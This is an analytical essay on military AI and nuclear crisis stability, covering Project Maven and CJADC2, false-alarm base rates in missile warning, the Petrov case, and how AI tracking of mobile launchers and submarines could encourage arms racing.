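Maven is the most advanced part of a larger American plan, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). The Pentagon launched it in 2019 to connect its forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and later added allies. It is a concept, not a single system. Its promoters first spoke of linking "every sensor to every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely view this aim as unrealistic and unhelpful. In October 2024 the Pentagon listed twelve functions that CJADC2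 systems should perform. They include tracking targets persistently, generating courses of action and selecting the best ones, so much of the chain described above is now an official requirement.

In an April 2025 audit, GAO found that six years after the launch, the Pentagon had no framework to guide spending or measure progress, and the services were pursuing their own projects largely in isolation. Officials at several regional and specialised commands could not explain how their work contributed to the plan. Overly strict classification kept commands from sharing data, and the officials GAO interviewed knew of nobody working on a solution. The Pentagon accepted two of the three recommendations and part of the third, but GAO still lists all three as open.

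The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. Yet the audit found that much of the American military still depends on people who copy data between screens, despite talk of seamless networks. Copying is slow and introduces mistakes, but the person who does it may notice that two sources disagree. A fully integrated system needs some other way to detect such disagreements.

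The plan also extends to nuclear forces. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy made integrating nuclear command, control and communications one of its five lines of effort.

### Ukraine and China

Ukraine has used this kind of software in a long war against a large army. Its own battle-management system, Delta, puts reports from drones, satellites and observers on a shared digital map. It has also used Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines commercial satellite images with classified intelligence. The Harvard Belfer Center study *Code, Command, and Conflict* credits that combination with helping Ukraine strike Russian positions accurately at long range during the liberation of Kherson in 2022.

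Wood and colleagues explain that MetaConstellation can also draw on radar, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts. Users can set rules that trigger an alert and ask questions in ordinary language. Wood and colleagues caution that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny. The Kherson campaign is also weak evidence of the software's effectiveness, because nobody can separate its contribution from that of the long-range weapons, the intelligence Ukraine already had and the skill of its troops.

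Much less is public about China. The Belfer Center group notes that China made "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technologies, an official part of its military modernisation in 2020, and that its laws oblige companies to cooperate with state security bodies. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. Their work is evidence of research into planning and training, but it does not establish that Chinese commanders have anything comparable to Maven. Outsiders know still less about how often such a system would be wrong, or how a Chinese officer would check it.

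## Early warning, false alarms and time to decide

The strongest argument that AI in C4ISR helps crisis stability is that it could improve warning. Software that spots the signs of an attack sooner and discards more of the harmless events that resemble one would give leaders more time to think and fewer reasons to panic. Whether this works in practice depends largely on how rare nuclear attacks are and what governments do with the extra minutes.

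### The fear of being second

Schelling's phrase "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack" comes from the title of his 1958 RAND paper, which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980). He imagined a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

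The earlier first-strike formula becomes simpler if the loss from continued peace is zero. Let L1 be a government's loss if it strikes first and L2 its loss if the enemy does, with p again the chance, as its leader sees it, of an enemy attack. A leader who wants to minimise expected loss strikes first when

L1 < p × L2.

If L1 is 80 and L2 is 100, the leader strikes only when p exceeds 0.8. Schelling reached the same kind of threshold by comparing the losses from the two possible mistakes. A leader who attacks a rival that had no plans to attack loses 80 needlessly, while one who waits for an attack that does come loses 20 more than by striking first. Striking first therefore makes sense only if the odds of an attack are better than 80 to 20, or four to one. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, used a similar comparison to assess American and Soviet forces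 and found no undue pressure on either side to strike first.

Better warning changes p. Suppose a leader is 90 per cent sure that a rival is about to attack. Before attacking, the rival would probably disperse its bombers and move its missile launchers out of their garrisons. Assume that such signs appear before nine attacks in ten, but also in one in five crises in which the rival does not intend to attack. If surveillance would detect any such signs and finds none, p drops to about 53 per cent and the leader waits. If surveillance misses the signs half the time, finding none lowers p only to 85 per cent, and the leader still strikes. Finding no signs is reassuring only if surveillance would probably have detected them. This is the strongest argument for AI that can search every image, although the same searching may also lower L1 by making a first strike more effective.

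Schelling then asked whether two peaceful governments could end up fighting because each one's fear increases the other's. He found that this need not happen if both calculate calmly and know the basic risk that the other will attack. That risk determines whether striking is justified, and further rounds of "he thinks I think" don't change the answer.

Imperfect warning systems change this result. Each government has to decide how much evidence it needs before it responds. If it requires less, it will miss fewer real attacks but may attack after a false alarm. Its rival then faces a greater danger of accidental attack and has a reason to lower its own standard, which makes the first government more nervous in turn. Both can end up worse off than if they had agreed to require more evidence. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because neither can observe the standard the other will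 apply in an emergency.

Schelling cautioned that better warning technology is not always stabilising. A government with a better detector can keep catching the same share of attacks with fewer false alarms. But a frightened government is likely to set the detector to respond to fainter signs instead, so that it catches more attacks but raises as many false alarms as before.

### Why most alarms are false

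Nuclear attacks are so rare that even an excellent detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that one in 10,000 suspicious events is a real attack, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless events. Out of a million events, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless events. Of the 10,098 flagged events, 99 are real attacks, or about 1 per cent.

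A second detector of the same quality helps enormously if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first:

| Detectors that must agree | Attacks flagged | Harmless events flagged | Chance that a flagged event is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two, independent | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| Three, independent | 97 | 1 | 99% |

The price is a slightly higher chance of missing a real attack, and the time it takes to wait for the extra confirmation.

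AI could improve these figures without a new sensor. If a classifier cut the rate of false flags from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent and still caught 99 per cent of attacks, a flag from that detector would be real about half the time. But the classifier would have to reduce false flags a hundredfold to match the benefit of a second independent sensor.

The one-in-10,000 figure is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true rate. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper on how to combine such signals, warns that estimates may be "fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them.

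*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes how the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) handled missile warnings during the Cold War. An alert from one kind of sensor led to a conference at which operators investigated it. If a second kind of sensor agreed, NORAD called a threat assessment conference. Only a high-confidence assessment led to a missile attack conference, which brought in the US president. The annual figures the paper uses for 1977 to 1983 total 999 conferences at the first level and six at the second. None is known to have reached the third. Requiring a second sensor to agree therefore stopped more than 99 per cent of the false alarms.

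A crisis weakens this protection, because leaders already think an attack is more likely. A flag from the detector in the example multiplies the odds of an attack by 99. In peacetime that raises p from one in 10,000 to about 1 per cent. If a leader puts the chance at 4 per cent before the flag, it rises to 80 per cent, which is the threshold for striking first when L1 is 80 and L2 is 100.

NORAD's rules had a similar effect. In their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, who found that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence. Signs of attack from any two were enough for high confidence. Political tension could thus take the place of a second sensor, so that a single false alarm could produce high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, NORAD would also treat an unexplained sensor failure as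 a sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it. Taking alarms more seriously when war seems close is reasonable, but it leaves a government less protected from error when an error would be most dangerous.

### Two sensors, one model

Satellites and radars work well together because they are prone to different errors. A warning satellite detects the heat of a rocket's exhaust, while a radar detects radio waves reflected by an object in flight. Sunlight can dazzle the satellite without producing a radar echo. Podvig (1994) describes the Soviet system as two layers that relied on different physical principles for this reason. But the Soviet Union never completed its radar network, so it depended more heavily on its satellites.

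If one model reads both data streams, much of this independence can disappear. The sensors still work differently, but a single program interprets their data using one learned pattern of what an attack looks like. It may classify a faint radar echo as a warhead because the satellite has just reported a launch. A radar operator who didn't know about the satellite report might have dismissed the echo as noise.

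In the base-rate calculation, the detectors are independent, and the second repeats only one in a hundred of the first one's false alarms. If a shared model raises that to one in ten, the chance that an event flagged by both is real falls from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If the second detector repeats half the false alarms, the chance is about 2 per cent and it adds almost nothing, though officers would still see two detectors in agreement.

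In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then falsely displayed a Soviet attack. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts that William Perry, then an undersecretary of defence, was woken in the night and told that 200 missiles were on their way. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI responsible for combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack. A realistic training tape contains the same data that the sensors would produce in a real attack, so somebody has to check another source to find the mistake, for instance by telephoning a radar station.

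Training is another common source of error. Missile tests and space launches provide real examples of rockets in flight, but no country has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers have to simulate one. Klare and Liang (2024) explain in *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, written for the Arms Control Association, that a model trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks may pick up quirks of the simulation that mean nothing in the real world, a problem known as overfitting. It might then mistake a conventional strike, or a single nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, for the start of an all-out attack. Two separately built models could share this fault if they learned from the same simulations.

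The lack of real attacks also makes it impossible to verify a claim such as "catches 99 per cent of attacks". A military can measure false alarms by running the software on years of harmless events. But to be 95 per cent confident that the software misses no more than one attack in a hundred, testers would have to see it detect about 300 real attacks without a miss. They can use simulated attacks instead, but the results are only as reliable as the simulations.

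Software also cannot replace a missing sensor. In March 2025, the research website Russian strategic nuclear forces reported that Russia seemed to be down to three early-warning satellites. A post that December called this part of the system "not in good shape", though another a few days later suggested that the satellites might still be working. Better algorithms would help Russia less than reliable satellites would. Schelling suggested that the richer side might pay to improve its rival's warning system, since both sides would suffer from that system's mistakes.

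### The Petrov case

The best-known false alarm occurred shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched missiles, eventually five of them. Relations between the two countries were very poor, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a command centre near Moscow, had minutes to decide what to report to his superiors.

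Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* gives Stanislav Petrov's reasons for doubting the missile warning. He expected a real American first strike to involve far more than the five missiles reported. He also knew the satellite system was not fully reliable, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported a false alarm, then had to wait more than twenty minutes to be sure. The satellites had registered sunlight on the tops of clouds as missile launches. His superiors later reprimanded him for failing to record everything in his logbook.

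Each of these doubts corresponds to a step in the base-rate calculation. Petrov had an idea of how likely such an attack was and how often the detector erred, and a second sensor did not confirm the alarm. A modern classifier trained on many images of sunlit clouds might have rejected the alarm before he saw it, which is the benefit advocates of AI have in mind. But a classifier built before anyone knew about the problem would have had no such images to train on. Petrov could doubt the machine because he knew it was new and unreliable, which he could not have learned from its output.

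Petrov's argument about the number of missiles was useful but not infallible, because a government might fire five missiles to destroy an opponent's headquarters before a larger attack. If a model learned from simulations that real attacks are always large, it would dismiss a genuine small strike as well as Petrov's false alarm.

The Petrov case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In *EKS*, a history of Russia's warning satellites, Hendrickx thinks that officers higher up might well have called off the alarm if Petrov had passed it on. In 1995, a false alarm did reach Russia's leaders. Russian radar detected a Norwegian scientific rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine, and the leaders had to decide whether to retaliate. They chose not to. Barrett and colleagues found no other case applicable to their model in which leaders faced such a serious false alarm in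 a period of low tension. From this one case, their formula gives an average chance of one in three that leaders would launch next time, but that estimate mostly reflects the lack of evidence.

### Does AI give leaders more time?

Horowitz argues that faster detection could "buy back time" as missiles get faster. He draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, instinctive judgement and slower, deliberate thought. A leader who learns of a possible launch three minutes sooner has three more minutes to deliberate, during which someone may discover that the warning is false.

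Barrett and colleagues' model makes it possible to estimate how much this could matter. They assume that operators need an average of y minutes to identify a false alert from one sensor, and that leaders have w minutes before they must decide. The chance that the alert is still unresolved when time runs out is

e^(−w/y).

The most likely value for y, the time needed to investigate an alert, is estimated at 3.5 minutes. For Russian leaders who receive signs of missiles from the American mainland and are willing to act on one kind of sensor, the most likely value for w, the time available, is 16 minutes. With these values, about 1 per cent of false alerts remain unresolved. If AI halved y to 1.75 minutes, that share would fall roughly a hundredfold, to about 0.01 per cent.

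But the result depends on the ratio of w to y. If the time leaders have also halves, from 16 minutes to 8, the share of unresolved alerts returns to 1 per cent. With 4 minutes it rises to 10 per cent, ten times the share before the military adopted the software.

Critics of the argument that AI gives leaders more time to decide expect that gain to be lost, because a rival can deploy faster missiles or move its submarines closer. Barrett and colleagues estimate that the most likely decision time for a missile launched from a submarine near Russia's coast is effectively zero, and better software cannot give leaders more time than the missile's flight allows. Horowitz himself notes that AI may speed up conventional war. Leaders who fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision may then adopt riskier nuclear postures, such as authorising commanders in advance to launch.

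A government's own commanders may also use up the time that software saves. Barrett and colleagues estimate that waiting for both satellites and radar to confirm an attack by land-based missiles takes about five minutes longer than acting on one of them. A military whose software saved five minutes could use them to wait for the second sensor, which would make it safer. It could also decide that the software is good enough that it no longer needs to wait. In their model, Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries require two kinds of sensor in calm periods but settle for one in a crisis.

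There is no public record of how a nuclear command has used time saved by AI, so neither side can prove its case. Evidence from conventional operations favours the critics, since US Central Command used its faster data systems to act on ten times as many targets a day rather than to spend longer on each. Nuclear commanders have far stronger reasons to be careful. Even so, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", though AI would remain subordinate to human authority. A faster process could give the president more time to reflect, but it could equally lead to an earlier decision.

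The pressure to decide quickly comes mainly from launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles before an incoming attack can destroy them. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) explains that the short time available makes the procedures "almost automatic", with little chance to correct an error. Launch on warning requires good warning, so a government that trusts its new AI may rely on the practice more. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, preferred forces that would not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when a warning came. A leader whose submarines will survive an attack can wait until the first explosion confirms the warning or evidence proves it false.

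Governments can also gain time without AI. Barrett and colleagues estimated that if the United States and Russia both verifiably kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median annual chance of a false alarm causing a nuclear war would fall from 0.9 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The model's uncertainty range under current arrangements is 0.02 to 7 per cent a year, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Unlike faster software, moving the submarines also gives the other side more time.

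Horowitz expects governments that are confident in their ability to retaliate to take fewer risks with AI, and vulnerable ones, perhaps North Korea or Pakistan, to find automation more tempting. He also thinks officers may trust a new system too much, then trust it too little after some failures and ignore it when it correctly identifies a false alarm. He allows that a little excess doubt might be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias.

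### AI around nuclear command

John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, accepts in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that AI could improve early warning and the verification of arms control. But he judges that the risks of much faster nuclear decisions, or of less human involvement in them, probably outweigh these benefits. He offers no calculation for this, but testing the warning software alone would not reveal these risks.

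Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear communications systems or formal decision procedures, but he considered its use in neighbouring systems "all but certain". The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many conventional sensors, intelligence databases and networks feed into them or could do so. For example, a classifier in Project Maven might label a convoy, and a language model might summarise the resulting report. An analyst might then use the summary to assess whether a rival is preparing for war. When that assessment reaches the president, nobody present may know that AI helped to produce it.

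That assessment can change p before any warning satellite detects anything. If it raises a leader's estimate from one in 10,000 to 4 per cent, a single false alarm from the detector described earlier is enough to push the estimate to the threshold for a first strike. A nuclear command could keep AI out of its own warning system and still be exposed to this error. Small mistakes in several models may also compound as they pass between systems. Shanahan doubts that any current simulation can capture how the whole system would behave in a real crisis.

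He also described the language models of 2025 as too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this part of his case is the most likely to become outdated. But better models would not solve the problem of hidden inputs, because a leader could still mistake two reports from one model for independent evidence.

Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Klare and Liang propose that governments keep early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorise a launch, and require a person to carry information from one to the other. This would stop a software error from reaching the weapons directly. But Lin points out that a leader can be formally in control and still have no information except what an AI has supplied. The same is true of the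 person between the two systems, who would need a direct line to the radar operators to catch a false alarm like the one a training tape caused in 1979.

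## Tracking a rival's forces and the incentive to build more

Governments decide years before any crisis how many nuclear weapons to build, usually without knowing exactly what their rivals have. AI can reduce that uncertainty by searching satellite images, radio intercepts and other data for launchers and submarines. A government that knows its rival has few missiles can safely build fewer of its own. But if it also knows where those missiles are, it may be able to destroy them, which gives the rival a reason to build more.

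### Counting a rival's weapons

Suppose intelligence agencies know only that a rival has between 100 and 300 missile launchers. A cautious planner prepares for 300. If better analysis narrows the range to 140 to 160, the planner can prepare for 160 instead. But a range of 280 to 300 would barely reduce the preparations needed, and a count doesn't show what the weapons are for. According to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, independent researchers found China's new missile silos in commercial satellite images, but experts still disagree about whether China wants prestige, safety from attack or nuclear superiority.

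The RAND study *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes how better intelligence could lead to a smaller American arsenal. If nobody could prepare an attack in secret, America's allies would feel safer even with fewer American weapons protecting them. The United States could then cut its arsenal, which would reassure its rivals. Geist and Lohn think this would take a good deal of luck, because all sides would need equally good intelligence, well-founded confidence in it, and benign intentions. If one side had much better intelligence, the other would probably feel exposed and become more suspicious.

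AI could also help governments check that a rival is keeping an agreement. If a treaty capped mobile launchers at 100, a classifier could compare new images of every known garrison with old ones and flag an extra vehicle or an unexplained building, leaving people to study the few images that matter. SIPRI's *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020) and Schörnig's *Artificial Intelligence as an Arms Control Tool* (2022) both discuss the opportunities and difficulties of such uses. At a 2017 RAND workshop, one group suggested that an AI might eventually run the whole arms control regime, monitoring compliance and ruling on violations without human input. Governments would have to accept a machine's verdict on whether a rival had cheated, a much bigger step than letting it sort photographs.

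False alarms are less dangerous in monitoring for violations than in missile warning. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 10,000 images of innocent sites, inspectors would have weeks to check the 100 suspected violations.

A treaty inspector needs to know how many launchers exist, whereas an attacker needs to know where each one is at that moment. Governments could exploit this difference, for instance by parking every launcher in the open on an agreed day and dispersing them afterwards. But the same software could help either an inspector or a bomber crew. For example, *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (Ding and Jiang, 2025), a Chinese study of how American military AI affects strategic stability, mentions an algorithm that a University of Missouri team trained to find suspected Chinese air-defence missile sites in satellite images.

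AI is also much harder to inspect than the missiles it might help to count. Ding and Jiang point out that a military can hide its software in ordinary data centres and update it within weeks, and that inspectors with full access to a model might still not understand what it can do. A government therefore can't easily prove that its tracking is less capable than a rival fears. Ding and Jiang argue that states arm in response to the threat they perceive, which may be larger than the real one.

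### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

If a country keeps its nuclear missiles on 100 trucks, and an attacker has probability q of finding and destroying each one, an average of 100 × (1 − q) trucks survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is q¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher (q) | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | About 1 in 38,000 |
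| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers can still expect retaliation from about ten. If that chance rises to 99 per cent, the attacker has a 37 per cent chance of escaping retaliation from them. Small improvements in tracking therefore matter most when tracking is already very good, which is also when they are hardest to make. To destroy a launcher, the attacker must find it, keep track of it, get a weapon there in time and hit it. Each step has to work 99.75 per cent of the time for the overall chance of destroying a launcher to reach 99 per cent. If each works 95 per cent of the time, about 19 launchers survive.

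The outcomes for different launchers may not be independent. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the whole tracking network fails, leaving all 100 launchers untouched, and that q is otherwise 0.99. The chance of destroying every launcher falls only slightly, from 37 to 35 per cent, but the average number of survivors rises from one to about six. Shared causes can also help the attacker. With a stolen dispersal plan that is right 99 per cent of the time and weapons that never miss, the chance of destroying every launcher would be 99 per cent instead of 37. The average number of survivors would still be one, because all 100 would survive if the plan were wrong.

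In a crisis, better tracking also lowers the threshold for striking first. If a leader would lose 80 by striking first (L1) and 100 by being struck first (L2), the threshold is 0.8. If better tracking cuts L1 to 40, the threshold falls to 0.4.

The threshold can also fall for the tracked country, even though its own surveillance hasn't improved. Losing its missiles would leave it open to blackmail, so its loss from being struck first might rise from 100 to 160. If it would still lose 80 by striking first, its threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

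That country can try to restore its security by building more launchers, but this is expensive. If the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the country needs 1,000 launchers instead of 100 to keep ten survivors. The attacker may then need more warheads. Geist and Lohn calculate that covering one moving launcher would take three 475-kiloton warheads, launched from a submarine ten minutes' flight away. At that rate, 100 launchers would take 300 warheads and 1,000 would take 3,000. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, puts the number of deployed US warheads at around 1,800. Better software on one side could give both sides a reason to build more weapons.

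Decoys cost less. If the country adds 100 dummy trucks that the attacker can't tell from real ones, the attacker has twice as many targets to hit. The country could also turn to launch on warning, despite the danger of false alarms.

### The counterforce debate

Since 2017, much of the argument over whether such a strike is becoming feasible has centred on the work of the American political scientists Lieber and Press. Their article *The New Era of Counterforce* argues that technology is making nuclear weapons harder to hide and protect. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their Belfer Center brief summarising the article, says that governments have relied on hardened silos, concealment and large numbers to protect these weapons. Accurate missiles have undermined the silos, sensors are undermining concealment, and arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War.

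There is strong evidence that missile silos have become more vulnerable. According to the brief, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and would have about a 90 per cent chance today. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, an attacker would have needed 49 warheads in 1985 for a 99 per cent chance of destroying one silo, and would need two now.

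Concealed forces are a harder case, and Lieber and Press accept that finding them "remains a major challenge". The American-led coalition had enormous trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991. Since then, the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data much faster. Submarines have not always been safe. Lieber and Press note that, at times during the Cold War, the American navy trailed every Soviet ballistic missile submarine on deployment.

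Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its nuclear arsenal. Cuts can be dangerous because they leave an attacker with fewer targets. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the chance of destroying all of them rises from 37 per cent for 100 launchers to 61 per cent for 50. Lieber and Press also see little to gain from restraint, because they consider arms racing "nearly inevitable" given that conventional forces need the same sensors and precision weapons. But even if the sensors are coming anyway, governments can still choose how many weapons to point at a rival's launchers and where to base those weapons.

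Critics of the counterforce thesis stress the delay between finding a launcher and hitting it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that an attacker would have to track launchers across a large country simultaneously, pass their positions to the strike forces and fire, by which time the launchers would have moved. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 6.7 kilometres of its starting point after ten minutes, an area of about 140 square kilometres. After thirty minutes the area is nine times as large. Hills and a limited road network would reduce it, but the attacker would still have to cover much more than a single point.

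AI can shorten only part of this delay, because it can speed up the decision to fire but not the missile's flight. Stanciuc cites a *New York Times* review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, in one of which two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science warned that AI could cut American nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. If a decision takes 15 minutes and the missile's flight another ten, the truck has 25 minutes to drive away. Cutting the decision to 90 seconds leaves 11.5 minutes and shrinks the area the truck could be in by almost 80 per cent, which is a large gain for the attacker.

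An attacker can shorten its weapons' flight time by moving them closer. Geist and Lohn find that one or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could cover a launcher, and that even conventional weapons might work if they could arrive within a few minutes. But a rival would notice such forces gathering near its borders and might feel it had to fire its missiles or lose them. The attacker would also be under pressure, because each chance to strike would last only minutes. Geist and Lohn suggest that governments could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance from each other's launchers, and could verify compliance. AI might help with verification, since inspectors could look for aircraft and ships that were too close without tracking the launchers themselves.

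The physics of the ocean makes submarines hard to track. Horowitz acknowledges that sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could alert an enemy when a submarine passes. But following it afterwards is much harder. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so an underwater drone that finds a submarine has difficulty reporting it, and small drones have little power for long pursuits. Even monitoring known chokepoints would take so many sensors that a navy would first need better batteries and smaller electronics, as well as better AI.

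This protection is very uneven. China's Type 094 submarines are two orders of magnitude noisier than their American and Russian counterparts, according to CSIS. In a crisis, American and allied forces would probably confine the Chinese submarines to protected waters from which their missiles could not reach most of the United States. Even AI that did little to help find a quiet American submarine could matter a great deal to China.

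The physical obstacles make a successful disarming strike unlikely for now, but they do less to prevent an arms race. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that one that almost works may be more dangerous than one that does. The target country has to plan for improvements over the decades its missiles will be in service, and it can't test the attacker's software. Some participants in the RAND workshops expected countries to regain confidence by fooling the software. A country that trusts its decoys has less reason to build more missiles, however well the decoys work.

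### The hunt for Iran's launchers

Two recent wars have tested whether modern forces can find mobile missiles, although Iran's carry conventional warheads. In June 2025, Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force. CSIS reports that Israel had prepared for years and smuggled attack drones into Iran. Hvylya, summarising an article in *Foreign Affairs*, puts the losses at about half of an estimated 400 launchers. Earlier hunts for mobile launchers in Iraq achieved little. CEPA, an American think tank, calls the campaign in Iran arguably the first to succeed against them on a large scale.

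The results from 2026 are harder to interpret. In March, Israel said it had destroyed or disabled about 60 per cent of an estimated 470 Iranian launchers (*US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers still intact*). In early April, after more than a month of bombing, American intelligence judged that about half were intact, while Israel thought only 20 to 25 per cent still worked. Israel Hayom (2026) explains that the Americans counted launchers trapped in tunnels as intact and Israel did not.

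How each side counts buried launchers would matter a great deal in a nuclear war. A conventional launcher buried for a week can't affect that week's fighting, but a nuclear missile could still destroy a city after its crew dug it out, so an attacker who counted it as destroyed would badly underestimate the danger. In May, The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal* reported a newer American assessment that Iran still had about 70 per cent of its mobile launchers and had regained the use of 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. Some of the increase since April may come from launchers that Iran dug out, though the estimates may also have changed for other reasons.

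By any of these counts, the attackers fell far short of the 99 per cent that a disarming strike would need. If they had destroyed 80 per cent of a force of 100 nuclear launchers, 20 would have survived. They also had weeks to search, and Iran revealed its launchers' positions by firing from them. Even so, sources quoted by CNN, in a report carried by KQ2, said that Iran had fired and then moved its launchers before anyone could track them. A nuclear attacker would have to find nearly all of its rival's launchers within minutes or hours, before the rival fired.

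The 2026 war in Iran is an imperfect guide to nuclear war. An attacker willing to use nuclear weapons could destroy a launcher without knowing its exact position, and might strike before the launchers left their garrisons. American forces used Maven in Iran, but the public counts do not separate AI's contribution from that of spies, drones and control of the air. CSIS doubts that the United States could be sure of controlling the air over China, and without that control, aircraft and drones could not wait overhead for a launcher to appear.

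### How rivals respond

China's nuclear forces have long been vulnerable. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) modelled nuclear attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured" in every case. According to *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu, 2013), China relied instead on "first strike uncertainty", meaning that it tried to keep a rival from being confident of destroying its entire arsenal. By that standard, an attacker with a 37 per cent chance of destroying every launcher may still be deterred, because there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one would survive. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence research institute NIDS, describes a similar view among optimists, who think that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly.

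Better American tracking might not lead China to build more if China were still content with that standard. But it now has about 620 warheads and has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts. Stanciuc reports that analysts widely expect it to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. Ding and Jiang present China's modernisation partly as a response to American AI, which they say could expose its missile bases and submarines. They say China is making its forces more mobile and easier to conceal, and developing drones, electronic warfare and lasers to weaken American surveillance and command. They put almost all the blame on the United States, but they describe the same mechanism as Geist and Lohn.

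This explanation doesn't fit the silos well, since anyone with satellite images can find them. CSIS applied Wu's model to China's present forces and estimated that no silo would survive an accurate American attack. By 2035, only two or three silo-based missiles would survive even if China filled its new silo fields. Mobile launchers would do better on high alert, but in the 2030s a strike might leave at most 22 of them, with fewer than 30 working warheads. However, an attacker would need more weapons to destroy the silos as well, with two warheads for each of 320 silos adding up to 640. CSIS thinks that using so many warheads, while also needing to hold weapons back against Russia, would make the attack very unattractive.

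NIPP's *Proceedings November 2023* (2024), from an American think tank that favours counterforce, rejects the idea that American targeting drives the race at all. It points out that Russia and China began expanding their arsenals well before the current American nuclear modernisation. The timing is a good argument against blaming the newest American weapons or recent AI. But Russia and China could have been responding to older capabilities, or to the trend towards better ones. American submarine missiles had become much more accurate long before that expansion, and an American research project was using AI to plan attacks on Soviet mobile launchers in the late 1980s.

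Russia's choices are clearer evidence of a link between fear of tracking and new weapons. Geist and Lohn report that around 2000 Moscow planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. It later invested in the Sarmat, a new heavy silo-based missile, apparently because it doubted that mobile launchers would survive. The Sarmat would probably not survive a first strike either, so Russia has more reason to launch it during an attack. Russia also began work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would use AI to find its way past American defences. Geist and Lohn infer these motives partly from Russian military debates, but both weapons make sense as a response to tracking and missile defence.

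North Korea may feel less pressure. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) describes the country's road-mobile launchers as "highly survivable once dispersed to the field". Yet North Korea has added nuclear cruise missiles on ships and is slowly developing missile submarines. A government can diversify its forces for prestige or to satisfy its navy, so new weapons alone don't prove that it fears AI.

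### Confidence and risk-taking with AI

Fear of tracking may also affect how much a government relies on AI in its own nuclear forces. Horowitz expects states that are confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI. A faster but less reliable warning system offers little to a state that knows its submarines will survive, but a state that expects to lose its missiles within minutes may accept the risk of error. The *Introduction* to the journal roundtable that includes Horowitz's article lists other steps a threatened state might take, including launch on warning, plans to strike first, and permission for field commanders to use nuclear weapons without further orders.

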